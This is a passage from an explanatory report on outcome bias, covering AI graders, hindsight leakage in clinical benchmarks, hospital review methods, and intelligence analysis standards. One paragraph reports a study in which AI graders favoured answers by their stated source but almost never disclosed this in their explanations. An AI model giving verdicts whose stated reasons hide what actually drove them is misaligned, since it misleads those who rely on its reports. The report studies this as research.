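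In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, after an update removed a feature the seller had advertised. The policy guaranteed refunds only for games played for under two hours, and left other requests to the seller's discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts when three similar past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve". One of those past cases involved a ban that made the player ineligible for a refund under the policy, so its "approve" label was plainly wrong.

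Across 65 requests under nine policies adapted from real ones, switching the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by about 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna. For Claude Haiku 5.5, approvals rose 31 points on a separate set of invented policies. The researchers had chosen requests on which DeepSeek was inconsistent, so these figures apply to close calls. In a separate run with DeepSeek, the effect fell from 43 points to 9 when the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy.

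These labels record what an earlier official decided, not how things turned out, so following them isn't outcome bias. It can be reasonable, because past decisions show how an organisation interprets a vague rule. But labels based on results have the same defect, because they can differ when the decisions are identical. Two mayors who decide not to evacuate on the same forecast get opposite labels if only one town floods, just as identical refund cases got opposite labels when the researchers switched them. A developer who gives an AI grader old cases marked "right" or "wrong" by their results should therefore expect those labels to affect its verdicts on similar close calls.

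### Patient records that include the future

Testing models on medical cases raises a related problem, because a hospital record contains both what the doctor knew when making a decision and what happened later. Nakayashiki, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models judged differently when given complete clinical timelines.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) sets out a way to count how often models given complete patient records judge earlier decisions using later evidence. Each decision in the hospital stay gets a separate check for whether the model explicitly relied on evidence that was not yet available. This error is a form of temporal leakage, in which a model that is supposed to judge as of a given date receives information from after that date. A human reviewer with the whole file could make the same mistake, but a test writer can prevent this form of it by cutting off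 the record at the time of the decision.

Cutting off the record does not keep out hindsight if someone wrote the case after learning the answer. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, compared different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients. Four fairly small language models had to pick the right diagnosis from 50 categories. They were correct 25.4% of the time using information recorded on arrival and the patient's earlier medical history. They were correct 39.7% of the time with short benchmark-style summaries, which one of the four models had written from the later records, and 45.3% of the time with the histories in the hospital's discharge summaries.

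Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version lowered all the scores by 3 to 5 points but left the gaps between them unchanged. The text still contained symptoms and abbreviations that pointed to the answer. A doctor may have learned some of these by questioning the patient on arrival, but the database doesn't record that conversation. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

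The details in a moral test could also reveal how a decision turned out. A journalist describing a mayor whose town flooded would probably mention the old levee and the engineer who had complained about it, but nobody would look for such an engineer in a town that stayed dry. If a test writer cut the flood from the first story but kept the levee and the engineer, a model could still guess the ending, and the mayor would still look more careless than the mayor of the dry town.

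### Blame, knowledge and intention

Judging a decision ex ante also means considering what the person could have known. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) report in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* that current models do this more than people do. The researchers gave 12 models stories about a patient whose drinking, smoking or drug use might have contributed to kidney failure. In different versions, the patient knew the risk, could easily have found out about it, or had no easy way to find out.

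People rated the patient about equally responsible in all three versions. The models gave similar ratings to the patient who knew and the one who could easily have found out, but much lower ratings to the one who had no access to the information. The models therefore came close to judging people by what they could reasonably have discovered. By that standard, a mayor who didn't open the forecast would also be at fault.

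This doesn't show that the models ignore outcomes. The patient needs a transplant in every version, so we can't tell whether the illness itself made the models assign more responsibility. A grader could excuse ignorance and still blame people more when the outcome is bad.

The models' ratings also did not predict what they would do with a scarce kidney. About 68% of people gave it to the other patient, who had no history of harmful behaviour. Models using extended reasoning did so only 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7%. Most models preferred to choose at random. A developer therefore can't find out whether a model would penalise the second mayor just by asking it how responsible the mayor was.

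Another finding looks like outcome bias but has a different cause. In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said he harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he helped intentionally. Almeida and colleagues found an even sharper split in GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, which always called the harm intentional and never called the help intentional.

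Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the source of the Knobe effect in small versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated harmful side effects 0.06 to 0.51 points more intentional than helpful ones before fine-tuning, and 1.60 to 3.83 points more intentional afterwards. The researchers could remove the effect by replacing the activity of a single critical layer with that of the same layer in the model before fine-tuning.

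This suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to describe the same state of mind differently depending on whether the result was good or bad. But models without fine-tuning are often poor at following instructions, and their average ratings here were mostly near the middle of the scale. The effect may have been small before fine-tuning partly because the models were not really answering the question.

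The Knobe effect concerns outcomes people foresee, not luck. In one of the test stories, Bill releases a gadget knowing that it will kill babies. Because he foresaw the deaths, a model doesn't show outcome bias just by blaming him more than someone who knowingly helps babies.

### When the grader knows the ending too

The strongest evidence that outcomes change a model's ratings of negligence and blame comes from models from 2023. The experiments on models from 2026 mostly concern tools, refunds and medical care, and none had a model rate the same moral decision with both a lucky and an unlucky outcome. They do show that a chance failure affects the next choice of some current models but not others. A developer therefore can't assume that a new model is free of outcome bias, or that a result for one model applies to another.

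Using an outcome-biased grader to check a consequence key would be especially harmful, because it would hide the key's mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, grading by results produced 40 wrong labels. A perfect grader would disagree with all 40 and agree with the key 60% of the time, so the evaluator would see that something was wrong. Suppose instead that the grader follows the result in half of the cases where the result and the quality of the decision conflict. It would catch only 20 of the wrong labels and agree with the key 80% of the time. The evaluator might conclude from the higher agreement that the key was better, when in fact the grader had become worse.

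Asking the same model again would not help much, since its answers may vary little and repeat the same mistake. Reading its explanations might not help either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested AI graders by changing the stated source of an answer. The graders favoured answers attributed to experts, then those attributed to other people, then those attributed to a language model, but they almost never mentioned the source in their reasons. Two of the graders, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, mentioned it no more than 2% of the time on tests of explanations and creative writing. A grader influenced by how a decision turned out might be just as unlikely to mention the outcome.

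The problem can grow if the grader also helps write the next test. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI models run companies through fifty years of technological change. A judge, the same model as the players, scores their decisions and then writes the briefing for the next period after seeing how the last period turned out. In one run, the briefing for 1990 highlighted a 1989 proposal at the physics laboratory CERN for a hypertext system, which became the World Wide Web. The proposal existed by 1990, so checking the briefing for facts from the future would not have caught the problem. But a judge without hindsight would have had much less reason to pick it out, and a company that invested in hypertext because of the briefing would have looked far-sighted.

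## How medicine reviews decisions apart from results

A patient can die even when the doctor chose the right treatment. The bypass operation in Baron and Hershey's vignette kills 8% of the people who have it, so a hospital can't treat every death as proof of a mistake. It can't ignore deaths either, because bad decisions cause some of them. Doctors have spent decades developing ways to judge care separately from its results, and researchers have measured how well several of these methods work.

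### The same care with a different injury

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether specialists could ignore how badly a patient had been hurt. They collected 21 cases in which an anesthetic had gone wrong and classified each injury as temporary or permanent. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except for a plausible injury of the opposite severity. They divided the originals and alternates at random into two sets. Then 112 practicing anesthesiologists who did not know the study's purpose rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, based on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

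The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Ratings were significantly worse for the more severe injury in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Every patient in that study came to some harm, so it can't show how the reviewers would have rated the same care without knowing the result. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) also tested ratings made without knowing the result. In the study, 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners received four cases, in versions assigned at random that said the patient had done well, said the patient had done badly, or left out the result. The table shows how many rated the care adequate in the three cases where the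 ending made a difference.

| Case, with the quality of care the researchers intended | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Injury (below-average care) | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 24% | 8% | 5% |

For the patient with abdominal pain, doctors who saw no outcome gave nearly the same ratings as those who saw a good one, so the bias was mainly to criticise good care after bad luck. For the patient with chest pain, the bias was mainly to excuse poor care after good luck. Hiding the outcome would therefore have led to less criticism of the first patient's doctor and more of the second's.

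The outcome did not significantly affect ratings of the fourth case, a headache that doctors had treated excellently. Plaum and colleagues suggest that everyone recognised the bad result as a rare event. In the other three cases, experience did not stop the outcome from influencing raters. Seniority also made no difference in a similar study by Banham-Hall and Stevens, reported in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* on the medical blog St Emlyn's.

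Telling hospital reviewers to comment on the reasoning instead of the result may not be enough to prevent outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors in six cases. In each case, the trainee settled on a diagnosis without considering an alternative, for example by treating pneumonia without thinking of a blood clot in the lung. The average mark out of 10 was 6.26 when the diagnosis turned out to be right and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when it was wrong.

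Yet about 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the trainee's reasoning and not the result. Someone reading those comments would have had little reason to suspect outcome bias. The supervisors also marked each trainee again after writing their feedback, and this made no significant difference to the scores. (Since every trainee had overlooked something, the passing marks may have been the mistaken ones.)

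### Structure, process and outcome

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005), first published in 1966, separates three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting of care, including equipment and staff. Process is what doctors and nurses do, such as taking a history, ordering tests and justifying a treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient. *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), still uses this division and gives the ratio of providers to patients as an example of a structural measure.

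For the two mayors, structure would include whether the town had a flood forecast and enough buses. Process would include whether the mayor read the forecast and weighed it against the drawbacks of evacuating. The outcome would be what flood damage the town suffered, if any.

Donabedian thinks process is often more relevant than outcome for judging whether a doctor practised medicine properly. An outcome depends on how well the doctor applied medical knowledge, but also on how much that knowledge can achieve and on other factors. A doctor can also reason well from inaccurate information. In one hospital, the pathologist reported a thickened womb lining in 60 to 65% of the tissue samples from a common procedure, while the true figure was between 5 and 8%. That reflects badly on the hospital, but by the ex ante standard, a physician who relied on such reports could still have reasoned well.

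Donabedian calls outcomes the "ultimate validators" of the quality of care. Nearly everyone agrees that survival and recovery are good, and deaths are easy to count. But he warns that outcomes may take decades to appear and don't show where the care went wrong.

### Adjusting for harder cases

Hospitals that do compare death rates have to allow for differences between patients. Suppose that nationally, 2% of low-risk patients and 12% of high-risk patients die after a certain operation. Dr Ames takes the high-risk cases other surgeons avoid, and Dr Bell mostly takes low-risk ones.

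| | Low-risk patients | High-risk patients | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ames** | 20 | 80 | 0.4 + 9.6 = 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| **Bell** | 80 | 20 | 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

Ames's death rate is 8% and Bell's is 5%, but Ames lost fewer patients than an average surgeon would have lost with the same mix, and Bell lost more. This comparison is a simple form of risk adjustment. Real systems estimate each patient's risk from details such as age and other illnesses, then add up the risks to get the expected number of deaths.

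The adjustment accounts for recorded differences between patients, but not for chance. If Ames were exactly average, the number of deaths among her patients would typically fall within about 3 of the expected 10, so 8 deaths is weak evidence that she is better than average.

It also can't correct for risks missing from the records. Suppose that 18% of frail high-risk patients die, compared with 6% of other high-risk patients, that nobody records frailty, and that all 80 of Ames's high-risk patients are frail. An average surgeon would lose about 15 of her patients, but the formula would still predict 10. So if Ames were an average surgeon, she would appear to have nearly 50% too many deaths. Normand and Glickman (1996) faced this uncertainty with elderly heart attack patients. After they controlled for how ill the patients were on admission, much of the variation in deaths remained, and some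 of it could have come from either the quality of care or unmeasured severity.

Record-keeping can distort the comparison too. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, note that hospitals differ in how thoroughly they record patients' other illnesses. A hospital that records more of them will appear to have sicker patients, which raises its expected deaths and improves its ratio without any change in care. Adjusting for recorded illnesses can therefore make a comparison more biased than leaving it unadjusted.

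Even a perfect adjustment would leave out whether the surgeon should have operated. If Bell persuades healthy people to have operations they don't need, few will die, but the formula will also predict few deaths, so his ratio will hardly change. Donabedian points out that a review of completed operations also misses the patients who needed one and never got it.

### Why process is easier to measure

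Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how much data each approach would need to distinguish two hospitals treating heart attacks. They estimated that 30% of patients would die without any of the treatments that trials had proved effective, such as aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, and 14% would die if doctors made the best use of all of them. They compared two imaginary hospitals, one that uses none of these treatments and one that uses them at 31% of their potential, which lowers its death rate to 25%.

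If each hospital treats 450 heart attacks a year, detecting this difference by counting deaths takes about three years. Checking who received the treatments reveals it after 27 patients in each hospital. For a smaller gap, between death rates of 30% and 29%, counting deaths would take 73 years, compared with four months for checking treatments.

Treatment use is the better measure mostly because the hospitals differ more on it, by 31 percentage points compared with only 5 for death rates. Mant and Hicks also assumed that the two hospitals had identical patients, and chose generous figures for how many lives the treatments save. Both choices make deaths look like a better measure than they would be in practice.

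Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, concluded that process measures should replace outcomes for judging performance. Hogan and colleagues provide some support for this. Their reviewers read the records of 3,400 patients who had died in 34 English hospital trusts, and judged that only 3.6% of the deaths were more likely than not avoidable. Trusts with higher adjusted death rates did not have a significantly larger share of avoidable deaths. If about 96% of deaths would probably have happened anyway, the total number of deaths is a poor measure of mistakes. However, the reviewers' judgments were imperfect, which could have hidden a real connection between death rates and avoidable deaths.

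### Good process scores without better survival

The best evidence on the other side also comes from heart attack care. *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compared 962 American hospitals on officially published process measures, including whether patients received aspirin and beta blockers, how quickly doctors restored blood flow to the heart, and whether anyone advised smokers to quit. Together, these measures explained only 6.0% of the variation between hospitals in adjusted 30-day death rates.

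A hospital could therefore do well on every published measure and still lose an unusual number of patients, because the measures left out too much of what keeps people alive. Mant and Hicks had acknowledged the same weakness in their own calculation, which omitted the skill of the cardiac arrest team and how well staff handle complications. The treatments do work, as randomised trials had shown. But some of the measures could hardly have affected the figure, since advice to stop smoking will rarely decide whether someone survives the next month.

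Outcomes are useful here because reviewers can measure them without first listing everything that might affect them. According to *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), outcomes can reflect every aspect of care, including those that are hard to measure. If a hospital has more deaths than expected and can't explain them, it has reason to look for something its checklist missed.

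Outcomes can also show that a criterion is wrong. Donabedian describes a standard operation for a dislocated hip, in which surgeons fused the joint in one position. The operation counted as good medicine for white patients but could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time sitting on the floor or in the saddle. A reviewer who checked only whether the surgeon had followed the standard would have approved the operation for both groups.

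Medicine can use outcomes without grading each decision by its own result. Researchers compare large groups of patients to learn whether aspirin saves lives. A reviewer then checks whether a particular doctor gave aspirin to a patient who should have had it, regardless of whether that patient survived.

### How well reviewers agree

A checklist works best when doctors already know what to do. For other cases, hospitals ask experienced clinicians to read the notes and judge the care. Donabedian describes how widely the instructions to reviewers can vary. At one extreme, the researcher Paul Lembcke wrote criteria so explicit that he compared them to a cookbook anyone could follow. At the other, a group told its reviewers to ask whether they would have treated the patient the same way, arguing that patients vary too much for a rigid list.

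Explicit criteria also depend on the people who write them. In one study, the criteria required doctors to examine the husband's semen before operating on a woman for a particular ovarian condition. None of the records mentioned the test, and the researchers dropped the requirement. The requirement may have been unreasonable, or all the doctors may have been making the same mistake.

*A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review* (Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues, 2013) combines the two approaches. A doctor scores the patient's admission, initial treatment and later treatment separately, then the care as a whole, from 1 to 6, and briefly explains each score. When two or three doctors reviewed the same notes, the reliability of their scores was 0.52, where 1 would mean that all differences in scores came from differences between the cases.

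Judging whether a death was preventable is harder. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, found a reliability of 0.27 for a single British review and 0.23 for an American one. So roughly a quarter of the variation in ratings came from the cases, and the rest came from differences between reviewers and other inconsistencies. Hogan and colleagues had trained their reviewers and given them a structured form, and reached a kappa of 0.45. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures.)

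Averaging several independent reviews improves reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.25, it takes 12 reviews to reach 0.8, the level Manaseki-Holland and colleagues use for a decision about a single death. Few hospitals could do that many reviews for every patient. Averaging also wouldn't remove a bias that all 12 reviewers share, such as thinking worse of the care because the patient died.

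Unreliable ratings can also exaggerate how often doctors make fatal mistakes. In about 9% of the individual British reviews, the reviewer judged the death probably or definitely preventable. After the researchers statistically removed the inconsistency between reviews, the share of deaths in that category fell below 1%. They recommend asking how good the care was instead of whether the death was preventable, because judging preventability requires guessing what would have happened with different care.

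Agreement would not prove the reviewers right, either. *Appropriateness of Care*, from the research organisation RAND, describes a study in which eight physicians judged when it was appropriate to clear a blocked neck artery to prevent a stroke. They also estimated how likely patients were to have a stroke or other serious result with and without the operation. Only two of the eight made overall judgments that significantly matched what their own estimates implied. A panel asked for a single verdict may therefore give one that its members' own estimates don't support.

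### Hiding the result from the reviewer

AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends keeping the outcome, good or bad, from reviewers who classify diagnostic mistakes. A hospital that reviews only deaths can't do this, because its reviewers already know that every patient died.

A hospital can at least choose cases without regard to how they ended. Hutchinson and colleagues did this with 1,566 patients who had heart failure or a chronic lung disease, of whom 119 died. Reviewers found that care fell short of good practice for 18% of the patients who died and 20% of those who survived, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly overall. The doctors reviewing the cases could see who had died, so this is encouraging for structured review. But the two groups were different patients, and if staff had taken more care with the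 sickest, outcome bias could have lowered those patients' scores to the same level as everyone else's.

The method's scale also lets the result influence the score somewhat. The lowest score is for serious lapses that harmed the patient or could have done so, and the next score up is for lapses that could not have caused harm. A reviewer who knows the patient died will probably find it easier to imagine how a lapse could have caused harm.

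Removing the outcome from a patient's notes may not be enough, because whoever wrote the rest may have known how the case turned out. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes the same problem in drug trials, where a committee that doesn't know which treatment a patient received may rely on a summary written by a researcher who does.

### Which practices carry over to moral verdicts

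Someone building a moral test could adopt much of this directly. A writer who doesn't know how a case ended could prepare the notes on it, stopping at the moment of decision. Several people could judge each case independently, and the test could report how much they agreed. They could score parts of the decision separately, such as whether the mayor read the forecast, consulted anyone and considered residents who couldn't leave without help. The cases could come from all the decisions a town made that year, instead of only those that led to an inquiry.

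Risk adjustment carries over much less well to AI moral judgments. The 2% and 12% figures for Ames and Bell's patients could only come from records of many similar operations. A city's ambulance service or a child protection agency may have comparable records, but none exist for one-off decisions.

Checking the criteria against outcomes also requires agreement about what the outcomes should be. Donabedian says that a profession's standards are only as valid as the agreement behind them about both facts and values. Doctors who disagree about aspirin can run a trial because they all want the patient to live. If they disagree about whether to tell dying patients the truth, a trial could measure whether patients who hear it sleep worse or live longer. A doctor who values honesty only for its effects might change the rule after seeing the results, but one who thinks patients have a right to know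 would not.

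## How intelligence agencies review judgments apart from results

A hospital can check its criteria against thousands of heart attacks, but intelligence agencies often face questions that arise only once, such as whether a country is hiding weapons or a man is living in a certain house. In that respect, their work resembles judging a one-off moral decision more than most medicine does. Analysts estimate what is true or likely, and politicians decide what to do about it, but when things go badly, critics blame the analysts too.

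### Iraq and Abbottabad

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. American-led forces invaded the following year and found no stockpiles of these weapons. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons and had failed to make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions instead of good evidence. Anyone with access to the agencies' sources could have noticed the unstated assumptions in 2002, before the invasion established that the agencies were wrong.

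In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that better work would have made the 2002 judgments about Iraq's weapons less certain but would not have led to fundamentally different conclusions. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of the book, explains that he blames the failure on the agencies' confidence ("slam dunk", in the words of the CIA's director, George Tenet). He doubts that harder questions from policymakers would have changed the analysis much. His argument can't be tested, but if he is right, an inquiry that looks for a mistake as large as the war will probably exaggerate the faults it finds.

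Suppose the estimate amounted to 95% certainty that Iraq was hiding weapons, and better analysts would have said 75%. Both would fail a test that marks each answer right or wrong. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result, would be 0.90 for the first and 0.56 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the more cautious analysts would get some credit. Yet if Iraq had been hiding weapons, the overconfident analysts would have scored better with the same reasoning.

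Analysts had a better result in the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, they debated whether he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to WUSF (2014), the CIA's lead analyst reportedly put the chance at 90 or 95%, the agency's deputy director at 60%, and others at 40%. President Obama, who later called it a "55-45 situation", approved a raid. US commandos found bin Laden there and killed him.

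If the chance really was 60%, raids based on the same analysis would have put commandos in a stranger's house four times in ten. The lead analyst gets the best Brier score from the result and the doubters get the worst, but one raid can't show whether the lead analyst read the evidence better or was just more confident.

Obama found the spread of estimates confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that one can always condense a range of probabilities into a single, clearer number. For example, someone who gave equal weight to estimates of 40, 60 and 95% should put the chance at 65%. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, puts more weight on Obama's complaint that he was getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and rejects the reading that Obama had settled on odds of about 50-50. The two views can be reconciled, because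 a president can need both a single number to compare the risks of raiding and waiting and a warning that the evidence behind it is thin.

An agency's reputation also depends on which of its judgments people remember. According to the CIA's *Issues for US Intel*, the prewar analysis of Iraq's politics and culture after Saddam Hussein was right, although policymakers apparently paid little attention to it. A reviewer who graded the agencies only on that subject would have rated them well.

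### Swinging between two kinds of error

Missing a threat and raising a false alarm are different mistakes, and an agency can reduce one by making more of the other. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes hypothetical analysts who must tell unstable authoritarian regimes from stable ones. Some regimes look more or less stable than they are, so every analyst makes mistakes, but analysts can choose how much evidence they need before giving a warning.

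The table shows a hypothetical example with 100 unstable regimes and 100 stable ones. Warning signs follow a bell curve in each group, and the two averages are one standard deviation apart for the first two analysts and two apart for the more skilled one.

| Analyst | Unstable regimes flagged | Stable regimes flagged | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids false alarms | 31 | 7 | 76 |
| Avoids misses | 93 | 69 | 76 |
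| Avoids false alarms, with more skill | 69 | 7 | 38 |

The first two analysts are equally good at reading the evidence. If a revolution surprises the first and critics demand improvement, the easiest response is to become the second, who will embarrass the agency with false alarms until critics demand the opposite. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics accused the agencies of failing to connect the dots before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and of connecting too many in Iraq. (That doesn't prove that the first criticism caused the second error.)

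Opinions of a decision can reverse even when the decision stays the same. After 2001, reformers wanted agencies to share more data, and critics faulted the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a shared network. After a soldier copied thousands of confidential documents from that network and leaked them in 2010, the CIA's refusal to join looked wise.

Tetlock and Mellers think agencies under this kind of pressure become defensive, setting up offices that symbolise reform but achieve little and obscuring their track records to give critics less to criticise. Tetlock and Mellers propose measuring accuracy over many forecasts and using the results to learn which training and methods work. Better methods could move an agency from the first row of the table to the third. They acknowledge that their curves are speculative, because nobody knows how close the agencies already are to the best possible performance.

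Whether the first analyst or the second is preferable depends on how bad a missed revolution is compared with a false alarm. That is a question of values, so even perfect measurement would not settle it. People who disagree about it may accuse analysts of incompetence when they really object to where the analysts set the threshold.

### What Directive 203 requires

In 2004, after intelligence failures over the 2001 attacks and Iraq, Congress required the agencies to adopt standards for analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a later version of the directive, requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely, and based on all available sources.

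The analysis must also meet nine standards of tradecraft. Analysts have to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. They should also address what the analysis means for the reader, argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgments, make accurate judgments, and use visuals where they help.

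The directive also defines words for probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" means 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. On this scale, the officials who discussed Abbottabad gave estimates of bin Laden's presence there that ranged from unlikely to very likely. The directive treats an analyst's confidence separately, and bars stating it in the same sentence as a likelihood. For example, two people might both put a coin's chance of heads at 50%, but someone who has tested the coin thousands of times can be much more confident in that estimate than someone who has never seen it.

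The standard on accuracy mostly assesses judgments by what analysts could have known when they made them. Analysts should make the most accurate judgments possible given the available information and its known gaps, and should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. They should also be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an event, partly so that others can check the judgment later. If an analyst writes only that a government "could" fall, others can't check the judgment because no later event would prove it wrong.

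### How well raters agree

Reviewers score reports on a rating scale that describes what counts as poor, fair, good or excellent for most of the standards. Researchers have built similar rubrics for AI moral reasoning. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had 15 people use a slightly shortened version of the intelligence scale to score 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The raters had postgraduate training in the arts or humanities and experience marking essays. They spent two hours practising and agreeing how to apply the criteria, then worked separately over four days.

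A single rater's total score had a reliability of 0.37, which Marcoci and colleagues class as poor. Reliability rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for all 15. Reaching 0.8 would take about seven raters, according to the formula for averaging independent reviews, compared with the 12 needed to judge whether a hospital death was preventable. The comparison somewhat favors the intelligence scale, because these reports were short and the materials contained every fact needed to solve the problems.

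One easy improvement was to drop the standard on visuals, which raised the reliability of three raters to 0.76, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. Raters had disagreed about that standard, and scores on it were only weakly related to scores on the rest of the scale.

ODNI's method already specifies three raters. But van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, notes that outsiders don't know how reliable the method is on real intelligence reports, or whether it measures adherence to the standards. The experiment also doesn't show whether the scale protects against outcome bias, because the problems were fictional and no rater could know what happened next. Someone reviewing a real report on Iraq usually does know, and the directive has no rule about hiding the outcome from reviewers.

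### Box-ticking and accuracy

Several raters in Marcoci and colleagues' study thought the scale rewarded the wrong things. One said it gave marks for "just putting headings and separating information", and another described a report that scored highly without answering the question. Analysts could also lose more marks for explaining a probability badly than for not explaining it at all, so a careful analyst might learn to attempt less.

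Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, object more broadly that respected insiders developed the norms of good tradecraft from experience, and the agencies adopted them without systematically testing whether they work. Some of these norms, they say, could even be making analysis worse. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in the agencies were resistant to measuring accuracy and preferred critical reviews. Lehner and colleagues warn that experts in other fields who assess themselves only through such reviews often learn the wrong lessons.

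Some evidence links the standards to accuracy. In *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) used seven of the nine standards to score 105 reports by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. Each report predicted a real event using public sources. Reports that scored higher for rigour tended to have better Brier scores, though the correlation was modest (0.36). When the researchers left out 50-50 forecasts and compared a report whose prediction succeeded with one whose prediction failed, the successful report had the higher rigour score about 75% of the time.

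About a quarter of the successful predictions came from reports with poor rigour, and some rigorous reports failed, so rigour and success should not be treated as interchangeable. Roughly a quarter of all the forecasts gave 50-50 odds. These were also less rigorous than the successful ones, and the events in question happened only 28% of the time. Many of these trainees apparently used "even chance" to avoid committing themselves.

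Rigour may not have caused the accuracy, because able trainees may both write better reports and make better predictions. The raters scored rigour before looking up the outcomes, but the events were real, and a rater who remembered one might have found the report that predicted it more convincing. Repeating the study with raters who can't know the outcomes would help separate these explanations.

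The standards can be useful even if they don't improve accuracy. A president who reads that a claim about Iraqi laboratories rests on one unverified source can decide how much to rely on it. That warning is just as useful whether or not the claim turns out to be true.

### Holding forecasters to process or to results

The objection to box-ticking is a reason to hold analysts accountable for accuracy instead of method. But according to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), agencies often hold them accountable for method and assume that accuracy will follow. Laboratory research had mostly supported this approach. People who expected to answer for results sometimes became anxious, thought less carefully or clung to failing plans.

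Those experiments were usually short and used tasks in which good methods fairly reliably produced good answers. For *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues instead ran a ten-month experiment in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and revise their probabilities as news came in.

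The researchers expected guidelines to help at first by steering people away from common errors. They thought that when conditions later changed, forecasters judged on method would keep following the guidelines, while those judged on accuracy would be free to try something else. Accountability for outcomes did help in the long run.

Chang and colleagues recognise that a different set of guidelines might have done better, since any comparison depends on how good the researchers' version of each system is. The benefit also may not extend to every subject. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made it worse.

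In the tournament, "results" meant a long record of probability forecasts on questions with clear answers. An analyst who has to answer for Iraq is held accountable for a single failure, which is very different. The experiment is good evidence for scoring analysts' forecasts over time, but it doesn't support holding an inquiry after each disaster.

### Scoring real intelligence forecasts

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) measured the accuracy of forecasts made at Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. From 2005 to 2011, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa included numerical probabilities with their forecasts in internal drafts. For example, they estimated a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

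Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The analysts' average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts cut 0.182 from that score by giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't, but added back 0.016 because their probabilities did not quite match how often the events occurred.

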